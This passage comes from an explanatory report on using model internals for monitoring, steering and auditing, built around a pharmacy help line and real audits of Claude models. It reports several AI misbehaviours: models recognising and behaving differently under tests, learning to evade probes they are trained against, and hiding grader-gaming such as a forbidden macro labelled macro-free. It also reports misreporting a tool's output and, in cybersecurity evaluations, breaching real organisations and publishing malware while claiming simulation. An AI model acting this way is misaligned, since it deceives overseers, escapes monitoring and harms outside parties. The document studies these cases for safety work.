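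People paid to break the system spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and no single technique got detailed answers to all eight target questions. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how well the probe would do alone. The researchers found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. This favours pairing a probe with a text classifier, although lower correlation doesn't mean the two are independent.

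Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system accepts prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. It sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. The help line could likewise send its highest-scoring replies straight to a clinician.

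### Sparse autoencoder probes at Rakuten

A probe can also take the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as input instead of the raw activations. In March 2025, Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with such probes on unfamiliar data. Later that year, Goodfire reported that they performed better than plain probes in its work with Rakuten.

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. It did not want to train on customers' real data, so the probes had to learn from artificial messages and work on real ones, in English and Japanese. Goodfire ran a small separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the main one and trained an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 12 of the smaller model. A classifier then used the features to label each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none.

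The SAE probes lost less accuracy than the plain probes when moved from artificial to real messages. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same small model to find the personal data. Larger models could match the probes when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

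Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from Google DeepMind's. The change from artificial to real messages may be larger than the changes in earlier studies. Google DeepMind classified whole prompts, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while Rakuten needed a label for each token. Goodfire's SAE had 8 features per activation dimension, while most earlier work used 32. A larger SAE may split one concept into many narrow features, and a small training set won't contain examples of them all. Language may matter too, since SAE probes did not beat plain probes on English-only data.

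These explanations are plausible, but Goodfire hasn't established which matters most. A replication by someone without a commercial interest would be useful. In an online exchange about Google DeepMind's result, the researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise much better. If so, we can't learn much from either result about how well SAEs separate a model's concepts.

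Goodfire also compared the SAE probes with a smaller language model fine-tuned to find personal data. The fine-tuned model did as well as the probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and better when partial matches counted. In favour of probes, Goodfire argues that an organisation already running them can add another target with few extra resources and without affecting the existing ones.

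The help line is closer to the conditions in which plain probes do well. Its replies are in English, and the engineer can train the probe on real ones if the help line's privacy rules allow. Its labels will contain mistakes, which is one point in favour of SAEs, because Goodfire's SAE probes also did better when some training labels were wrong. An SAE with 65,536 features would take about 537 million multiplications per token. That is under 1% of the model's computation but 65,536 times as much as the plain probe uses, so the engineer should try the plain probe first.

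### Responding to a flag

A flag can lead to a log entry, a second check, a delay, a refusal or a human review, and the threshold should be stricter for more disruptive actions. Anthropic's December 2025 test was a shadow deployment, meaning the system scored real traffic without affecting users. The help line could start the same way and compare the flags with pharmacists' judgements before it holds any replies.

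The monitor can only hold a reply that the patient hasn't seen. Many chat services display each token as the model produces it, but the help line would have to wait for the complete reply and its score. Most patients would notice only a short delay, while about 1% would also wait for the database check. If someone describes chest pain, even a short delay may be too long, so the help line could show fixed emergency advice immediately and hold only the model's own text.

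How much an operator relies on a probe also depends on what else checks the same text. In a two-stage system, the second stage checks only the replies that the probe flags. It can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses, so the whole system's recall can't exceed the probe's. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for the company's internal use of its own models. It starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people.

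Anthropic is cautious about using model internals to detect misbehaviour by the model itself, which is harder to spot than dangerous requests from users. The monitors that Lindsey described in December 2026 look for problems in the model's thinking that don't appear in its written reasoning. Anthropic already runs some in production, but only as an additional source of warnings. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

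Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable, so the help line should not reward its model for getting low probe scores.

### Drift and model updates

A probe can get worse even if the model stays the same, because patients' questions change. Patients might ask thousands of questions about a new weight-loss drug that was not in the training data, and the probe may flag correct answers about it.

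The number of flags that remain after the second check gives a much clearer warning than the probe's total, although the total is the easiest thing to track. Most of the probe's 10,890 daily flags are false alarms, so if the model started to invent twice as many facts, the total would increase by only 8%. If replies were independent, chance alone would rarely cause a change that large, since it would rarely move the total by more than about 200, but a busy week of unusual questions could. The flags that remain after the second check would increase by 81%, from 1,055 to about 1,910.

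Missed cases are harder to track. About 100 bad replies a day would be among the 989,110 that the probe did not flag, so a pharmacist would have to read roughly 9,900 of them to find one. Checking replies that scored just below the threshold takes less time, as does investigating complaints from patients and doctors. Neither gives an unbiased estimate of recall, but both can reveal new kinds of error for the engineer to add to the training data.

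After a model update, the engineer should retrain the probe even if the old one still seems to work. The labels can be reused because they describe the text. The engineer runs the stored replies through the new model, records the activations and refits the probe, which is quick for 8,192 weights and one constant. Obeso and colleagues found that labelled answers from one model could train effective probes on others. But the new model may invent different kinds of facts, so the training data should also include some of its own replies.

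Goodfire's design for Rakuten avoids part of this work because its probes read the small separate model, whose activations don't change when Rakuten updates the main one. For the help line, an 8-billion-parameter model would add roughly 11% to the computation per token. It may also contain less medical knowledge than the main model, which could make an invented drug interaction harder to recognise, though this hardly matters for spotting a phone number.

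The engineer also needs to set the threshold again, because a retrained probe may flag a different share of replies at the same threshold. The engineer can do this before the update reaches patients by having the new model answer a sample of recent questions and scoring the replies without sending them.

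## Changing a model with what was found

The help line's monitor can hold back a bad reply, but the model will keep inventing facts until somebody changes it. An engineer can steer its activations while it runs, edit particular weights, or retrain it on changed data. Steering is worth trying for a behaviour the model already shows sometimes, such as admitting that it doesn't know. Editing weights is for correcting a single wrong fact, and retraining is for changing a habit the model learned in training. All three methods need to be compared with an instruction in the prompt, which takes minutes to write.

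### Steering in practice

Steering replaces an activation h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction and α sets how far to push. The usual way to find v is to compare examples with and without the wanted behaviour. In the recipe that *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) follows, the researcher writes some prompts that bring out a trait and others that suppress it, and the model answers them all. Another model discards answers that are incoherent or don't fit their group. The average activation of one group minus that of the other is v.

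Suppose the help line wants its model to admit doubt more often. Two doubtful replies have activations (0, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 1), which average (1, 2, 1). Two confident replies have (0, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1), which average (1, 1, 1). The difference is v = (0, 1, 0). With α = 2, adding αv to the activation (2, 1, −1) gives (2, 3, −1).

The engineer chooses α by plotting the wanted effect against lost ability. Suppose the model invents a fact in 20% of its replies to a set of hard questions and gets 86% of general medical questions right.

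| α | Invented facts on hard questions | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 86% |
| 2 | 17% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 14% | 83% |
| 6 | 13% | 71% |

Raising α from 4 to 6 reduces invented facts by one more point but lowers accuracy by 12 points, so the engineer would stop at about 4, then measure the effect again on new questions. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, point out that each vector needs its own α, and that steering every token can make the text worse whatever α is. They propose learning α and v together and steering only a few tokens of the prompt.

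### AxBench and the lead of prompting

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma models, of 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used lists of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, with 144 training examples per concept. Each method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it 0. For the steering methods, they tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions and scored the best one on the other half. They also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concepts in text.

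| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages, as above | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but nearly the worst at steering. A likely reason is that later layers make little use of the direction it detects. Prompting worked better on the larger model, scoring 1.07 compared with about 0.7 on the smaller one. Stronger steering always made the models worse at following instructions.

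Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, narrowed the gap. They thought poor labels had held sparse autoencoders back, so they matched features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and tuned the strength for each feature. On several topics, the features then steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though still not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for production. (Auditors use it, for example, to check whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test.)

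It is also easier to make a model mention a bridge than to make it get a fact right. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) tested features that an existing method had selected as predictors of hallucinations. The features strongly affected the model's scores on multiple-choice questions, but did not correct errors more reliably than other features. This fits the earlier experiments on medical questions, and it is why the vector above is meant to make the model admit doubt.

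### Which features steer

Features with the same label can have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates – May 2026*, describe two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. When they asked a model the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature feeds later features for colour codes. When they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

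The researchers then tested whether a feature's connections to later features help predict whether it will steer the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in 10 groups of three to five similar features, where only one feature in each group affected the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would give 0.5. With only the texts that activate each feature, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the later features improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the tokens each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. The test is small and the researchers call such notes preliminary, but the results suggest that an engineer should try several candidate features instead of trusting a label.

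### Editing weights

Weight editing grew out of the view of MLPs as memories. An MLP's neurons produce a list of numbers, the key k, and a matrix W turns it into a value, Wk, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used a form of patching to look for the place where GPT models recall facts. MLPs in the middle layers mattered most, at the last token of the subject's name. Their method, ROME, changes W at one such layer so that the subject's key retrieves a new value u. Leaving out a correction for how common different keys are, the edit is

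W′ = W + (u − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Suppose ibuprofen's key is (1, 0), its current value is (1, 0) and its new value should be (0, 2). The edit shifts ibuprofen's value by (−1, 2). But if a similar drug has the key (0.8, 0.6), its value also shifts, by 0.8 × (−1, 2) = (−0.8, 1.6). Only a key at right angles to ibuprofen's, such as (0, 1), keeps its old value. ROME's correction reduces this interference but doesn't eliminate it.

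ROME was an impressive result in 2022, but later tests found several problems. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) showed that the layer where patching locates a fact is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) found that edits often failed to carry over to related facts, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. At the help line, a model with an edited dose limit might still use the old limit when a patient asks how many tablets the limit amounts to. *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that models edited many times in a row gradually forgot earlier edits and got worse at other tasks, and that eventually a single edit could cripple them. Follow-up work traced ROME's sudden collapses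 to a detail of its code and fixed the problem.

Orgad and colleagues count these targeted changes among the most actionable outcomes of interpretability, "though not yet fully practical". They are also a poor fit for the help line, because its 1,000 bad replies a day don't come from one wrong fact, and a pharmacist can correct an entry in the drug database far more easily than a weight matrix.

### Tracing a habit to the training data

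Developers often finish a model with preference training, which uses pairs of responses to make the model more likely to write the preferred one. The pairs can also teach unintended behaviour. Ai2, a research institute, publishes its Olmo models with their training data, intermediate versions and training recipes. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire had used these materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples. The preference dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 pairs.

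In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran a sparse autoencoder over the preferred and rejected responses in every pair. They grouped features that tend to occur together, and grouped pairs on similar topics. They then looked for features that were unusually common in the preferred responses on one topic. Suppose that 50% of pairs on sensitive topics have links only in the preferred response and 10% have them only in the rejected one, a difference of 40 points. If the difference in the rest of the data is 10 points, the 30-point excess predicts that training will teach the model to add links on sensitive topics.

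After training Llama-3.1-8B on the data, Bhalla and colleagues compared these predictions with the actual changes in its responses. The predictions explained 90% of the variation between groups of features (R² = 0.9). A second version, which makes predictions for narrow types of prompt, had an R² of 0.58.

The analysis found pairs in which the preferred response went along with a harmful request because it was framed as fiction. Models trained on the data did refuse fewer harmful requests, and *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* separately reports that Olmo 3 became less safe at this stage. The model also learned to add links, which were almost always invented. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* suggests that it had learned what looks helpful to a rater. Another habit was an enthusiasm for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which few people would have thought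 to test for.

Bhalla and colleagues tried several fixes, including removing the responsible examples and changing the reward. If r is the original reward and s measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted concept, the new reward is

r′ = r − λs

With r = 2, s = 1.5 and λ = 1, the response earns only 0.5. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, this was the only fix that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without making models refuse harmless ones. The narrow habits were harder to remove. The best fix reduced all four tested habits on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and that reduction was partial. Of the four habits, inventing links is the closest to the help line's problem.

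In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on a sample of 25,000 example answers and studied seven behaviours, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour generally worked no better than removing 10% at random, with refusal as the main exception. Even deleting all the bold formatting from the data did not make the model use less bold. They suspect that the model had picked up most of these habits earlier and that any training as an assistant brings them out. Their setup was small and used demonstrations instead of preference pairs, so it doesn't directly contradict Goodfire's results. But it does show that finding examples of a habit in the data doesn't establish that they caused it. Testing that requires retraining without them and comparing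 the result with random removal.

The help line can't check most of its model's training data, because developers who publish weights often keep that data private, but it can check the examples it used for its own fine-tuning. The engineer should first have a language model read them. This is simpler than using activation-based methods, and it beat them in Rosser and Lee's test with planted bad data.

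### When a detector becomes a training signal

The help line already has a probe for invented facts, so it could reward the model for replies with low probe scores. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reports using a similar method on Gemma-3-12B for about $2,500. Invented facts fell by 58%, but only about 10 percentage points of that drop came from the model making fewer errors in the first place. The rest came from using probes to find errors as the model wrote and having it correct or retract them.

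Critics object that a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique". The post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* summarises the critics' claim that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. Developers would then lose an independent check on whether training had worked.

The evidence so far suggests that the results depend a lot on how the probe is used in training. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, let the training signal pass through the probe into the model's activations. With a fixed probe, the model shifted its activations past the probe's threshold and still produced harmful text. When they kept updating the probe, harmful behaviour fell substantially, and a newly trained probe could still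 detect harmfulness about as well as before. But the new behaviour was sometimes odd. One model, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, a "bomb dish". A help line would not want its model to avoid errors by answering a different question.

Goodfire instead ran its probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the new model's text. The new model could therefore improve its score only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own activations. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared this method with continually updated probes for reducing harmfulness. At the same level of general ability, the frozen copy produced models that were less harmful and easier to monitor. Across their experiments, the original probe mostly kept working if no training signal had passed through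 it. If one had, retraining a linear probe usually restored detection. They also found cases where the information moved into a form that no linear probe could read. Fel and colleagues work for Goodfire, which sells tools for this kind of training.

Retraining a probe requires reliable labels. The help line can get them from pharmacists, but a developer worried about hidden deception may have no way to label the cases that matter, so the critics' argument is much stronger in that situation.

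Training against a probe can also make it a worse check, even if the model doesn't learn to evade it. Suppose the probe catches 900 of 1,000 bad replies, and training eliminates 700 of those 900 but none of the 100 it misses. Bad replies fall by 70%, to 300, but the probe now catches only 200 of them, so its recall drops from 90% to 67%. Its correct flags fall by 78%, which overstates the improvement. The help line should therefore measure the result with pharmacists' labels. The help line also has little reason to train against its monitor, since most of Goodfire's reduction came from using probes while the model wrote.

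### Choosing among a prompt, a fine-tune and a steering vector

The engineer tries an instruction to say so when unsure, a LoRA fine-tune on replies that pharmacists have corrected, and the steering vector with α = 4. These are invented results, from 2,000 hard questions and 2,000 ordinary ones that the model should answer:

| Version | Invented facts (hard questions) | Unneeded refusals (ordinary questions) | General accuracy | Time per reply |
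|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 20% | 2% | 86% | 8.0 s |
| Prompt | 13% | 4% | 86% | 8.0 s |
| Fine-tune | 9% | 3% | 85.5% | 8.0 s |
| Steering | 14% | 9% | 83% | 8.1 s |

Steering does worse than the prompt on every measure. The fine-tune beats the prompt on invented facts by about four standard errors, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in refusals could be.

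Even small increases in the refusal rate matter, because each extra percentage point leaves 10,000 more patients a day without an answer. If these effects carried over to ordinary traffic, the prompt would prevent 350 of the 1,000 daily bad replies but cause 20,000 extra refusals, or 57 for each bad reply prevented. The fine-tune would prevent 550, with 18 extra refusals for each, and steering would prevent 300, with 233 for each. The help line might reasonably use the prompt now and replace it with the fine-tune once that has passed its release tests. It should also test the two together. Steering would be worth reconsidering if the model tended to stop following its instructions in long conversations, since the vector can be applied at every token.

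### Releasing the change

Regression tests check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The help line's tests should cover common doses, emergency advice, misspelt questions and harmful requests, since Dolci shows that training for one purpose can weaken safeguards. The average score can stay the same when 30 answers are fixed and 30 others break, so a pharmacist should read every answer that went from right to wrong. The engineer should set the pass marks before seeing any results. A new prompt needs the same tests as new weights, including a recheck of the probe and its threshold.

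The new version then goes to a random 1% of patients, who receive about 70,000 replies in a week. At the rates in the previous section, about 74 of these replies would still be flagged after the probe and the database check if nothing had changed, and about 134 if the model invented twice as many facts. A limit of 100 flags would rarely stop a harmless update and would almost always catch a doubling. The engineer should also compare these flags with flags from patients still on the old version, because an unusual week would affect both groups. If the new version stays under the limit, it can go to 10% of patients and then to everyone. A fault that affects 1 reply in 100,000 would probably not appear in the first week, so monitoring has to continue at each stage.

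To be able to roll back, the help line must save the old weights, prompt, probe and threshold as one set. Removing an instruction, a steering vector or a LoRA adapter is quick, while reloading a full set of weights takes longer. The serving engine must also discard any cached results from the withdrawn version. The engineer should rehearse the rollback before any patient uses the new model.

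## Using internals in release audits and incident investigations

A release test is only useful if the model behaves in the test as it does with patients. Suppose the help line's fine-tuned version invents no facts in 10,000 replies to test questions, but pharmacists find that it still invents a fact in about one in 2,000 replies to patients. At that rate, the test should have found about five, and the chance of finding none is under 1%, so the engineer has to work out what is different about the test.

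### From an odd result to a finding

The engineer begins by listing rival explanations and looking for experiments on which their predictions differ.

| Explanation | New questions about the same drugs, in the test's format | Old test questions, reworded to sound like patients |
|---|---|---|
| The test covers easier drugs | Still no invented facts | Still no invented facts |
| The fine-tuning data contained the test questions | Invented facts return | Few or none |
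| The model recognises the tidy format and is more careful | Still no invented facts | Invented facts return |

Both experiments use only inputs and outputs, so they should come first. If only the rewording brings invented facts back, that suggests the format is responsible, and the engineer can then read the activations. If descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) mention an exam at many tokens in the test replies but almost never in replies to patients, the model probably represents the difference between the two settings.

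To find out whether this affects the answers, the engineer steers against the corresponding direction during the test, then repeats the test with random directions of the same length. If invented facts return only in the first case, the representation affects the answers. The reworded questions provide independent confirmation, because their results don't depend on whether the NLA is right.

The final step is to state what the finding changes. The help line would rewrite its test questions and base its release decision on a rate of 1 in 2,000 instead of 0. But the rewording alone would have justified both changes. Internal evidence affects a decision when behavioural experiments can't settle the question, for instance when nobody can write a test that the model doesn't recognise as a test.

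### The zero in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Anthropic had this problem in 2025. One of its tests puts a model into 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, where it could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence, when nobody seems to be watching. According to the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in these scenarios, but in over 80% of them it remarked that it seemed to be in a test.

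The researchers had already found four sparse autoencoder features that became more active on such tests as training went on, including one labelled "Fake or suspicious content". They added six related features and four directions made from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then repeated the tests while steering against each of the 14 directions at every token.

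| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour, steered | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Mostly 0–5%, at most 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

In the honeypots, steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Steering against ten random features at the same strength had a smaller effect and produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the increase in misbehaviour.

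The often-quoted rate of roughly 8% from this audit comes from the most effective directions on one test, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. It is also imprecise, because the 95% interval for 8 cases out of 100 runs from about 4% to 15%, which includes Sonnet 4's 11%.

Steering may also have done more than suppress the model's recognition of tests. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing any reasoning about it, which is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves. Anthropic suggests that steering might have weakened the model's reasoning. A direction could also combine recognition of tests with something about ethics, although the prompts used to make the four paired directions don't mention good or bad behaviour.

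A version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training was more sensitive to the same steering, and on the honeypots some directions pushed it above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic concluded that part of the improvement during training probably came from recognising tests, but that the model's behaviour had also improved independently. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, reached a similar view without using internals, because the model had also improved on parts of the evaluation that were indistinguishable from real use. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* notes that Sonnet 4.5, when steered, was still at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models.

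Anthropic released the model, and probably would have done so without the internal evidence, since the measured rate was zero. The steering experiments gave it a better reason by showing that the model did no worse than its predecessor even when it was less able to recognise a test. The experiments were worth running because the decision might well have been different if steering had raised the rate to 40%.

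Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations still largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

### Three findings from the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. It still did so when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the NLA descriptions of tokens before that word already mentioned Russian, so the word was probably not the cue. Across five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

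This suggested that training had taught the model to guess a user's native language from faint cues. The researchers looked for training examples that could have caused this and found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with untranslated answers. Of the cases in this section, this is the one where internal evidence most clearly led to a repair. A search for training examples with mismatched languages would have found the same fault, but the NLA gave the researchers a reason to run one.

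The audit also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a tool's output. In one test, the correct answer to a sum was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. It might have been planning to deceive the user or relying on its own arithmetic. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, and the researchers interpret this as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning a lie.

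An attribution graph supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model was processing the question, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. A model that relies on its own arithmetic over a tool's result needs training to report when the two disagree, whereas a plan to deceive would call for a much wider investigation. The false report is a fault in either case, and behavioural tests had already found it.

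The third finding was that the model recognised some tests without saying so. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In ordinary conversations, the rate was below 1%.

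Nobody can observe what the model recognised, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It was higher on tests than in real use, rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic. But a score of 26% doesn't mean the model was 26% sure it was being tested. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer.

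The measure can help auditors choose which tests to rewrite or give less weight. The researchers prefer NLAs to the easier method of asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test, because a follow-up question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole transcript and its answer may be dishonest.

### What the auditing benchmark adds

The benchmark with the deliberately misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5 is useful because it has a known right answer, which none of these audits had. Agents without access to the model's training data found the root cause in 12–15% of runs with an NLA and in under 3% without one. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only if its training data included the planted documents. The NLA's training data did not include them, but the NLA started from a copy of the misaligned model and could have inherited some knowledge of them.

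The documents described 52 supposed biases in how AI systems are graded, and further training taught the model to act on 47 of them. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. They did help link a habit to its cause, so they seem more useful for explaining odd behaviour than for discovering it.

Agents that could search all the training data did worse than those that could search only the pretraining data, because they expected the cause to lie in the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

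The grading also deserves some caution. An AI model graded the reports using an older rubric, to which the researchers had added credit for evidence from internals. They checked the model's grades against 22 reports they had graded by hand. The added credit is reasonable, since internals can reveal the cause without any training data, but it favors the kind of tool they were testing.

### Reasoning that Claude Mythos and Fable leave out

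During an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos models, researchers examined a training task that prohibited macros. The model had used one and labelled its work as macro-free. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the model's written output did not. An ordinary check of the code would have found the macro, so the NLA mainly helped to distinguish concealment from a careless label.

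Anthropic also gave its staff a 24-hour window to test Mythos Preview before making it available in agentic tools inside the company. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of that model's system card, describes about 12 parallel investigations by specialists in alignment, interpretability and security. The specialists found no coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviours, so the testing provided less protection than its breadth might suggest.

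Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 says that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals showed awareness that these actions were transgressive. The model also didn't always write down its reasoning about being graded. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the system card, about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks with a high risk of cheating showed hidden awareness of grading, and 6% involved actively exploiting it. In real use, the rate of hidden awareness was about 3%. The awareness affected how the model presented its work more than the code itself.

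Anthropic released Mythos 5 despite these findings. It later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not shown how severely the model could misbehave. Evidence from the model's internals had identified the right kind of problem, but not its severity.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions on 9 November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment remained "low" but objected that Anthropic should have triggered one of its AI autonomy thresholds. Mythos 5.2 can do more without writing out its reasoning, so written reasoning that shows no problems is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be.

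### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to be practising on simulated targets and were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. A setup mistake had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet.

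At first, Anthropic blamed this mostly on the faulty setup, because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation. In September, after finding a fourth incident and running more experiments, it revised this account. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that Anthropic should not have inferred the models' beliefs from what they wrote.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. It claimed to be in a simulation, and the researchers tested that claim in several ways.

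| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Show the evidence from the incident to a fresh copy of the model, one piece at a time | The copy judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly did so in about 1% of its actions |
| Rerun the model from just before it committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real | It said that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before |
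| Insert a reminder of which systems the task covered | It stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came last, in 40% if it came three turns earlier, and in none without it |
| Read NLA descriptions where the model called its surroundings simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) had descriptions suggesting that they were real |
| Use the template lens, which compares an activation with the average activation before a given word | Words such as "perhaps" were slightly elevated at 11.6% of tokens in such sentences, compared with 8.2% in matched text |

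The first three methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, and their results already show that the model's stated belief was a poor guide to its behaviour. Anthropic considers the NLA and template lens results inconclusive on their own. It gives a comparison rate for the lens but not for the NLA's 19%. This omission matters because NLAs can invent things.

The researchers also applied the NLA to the model's answers when they asked whether it might be causing harm. For about 4% of the answers that denied harm, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalising. But if a model is writing an argument for continuing, the description "building a justification for continuing" may simply summarise the text. Another model, an unreleased one that Anthropic uses for research, allowed a better comparison. Signs of rationalising appeared in 10 of 210 answers where it said it would not attack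 a real target but continued anyway, and did not reliably appear in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped.

Claude Opus 4.7's behavior was easier to understand, and experiments found its cause without looking inside the model. The model wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often the model acted against it (67% of runs, compared with 69%). A notice prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

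Anthropic responded to the incidents with new release tests, live monitors and changes to its training. These measures would have made sense even without the internal evidence. Anthropic also found that a version of Mythos 5 with more training on respecting boundaries scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released version. The researchers trust written reasoning and follow-up answers the most, because they have more experience interpreting them.

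Internals could still matter for monitoring. A monitor that reads transcripts would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. With that reasoning removed from the transcripts, the monitor would have flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, since the same monitor would have caught the research model only because that model wrote about the harm it had caused. An internal signal that didn't depend on the model's account could help in both cases, if researchers could make it reliable enough.

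### The investigation at OpenAI

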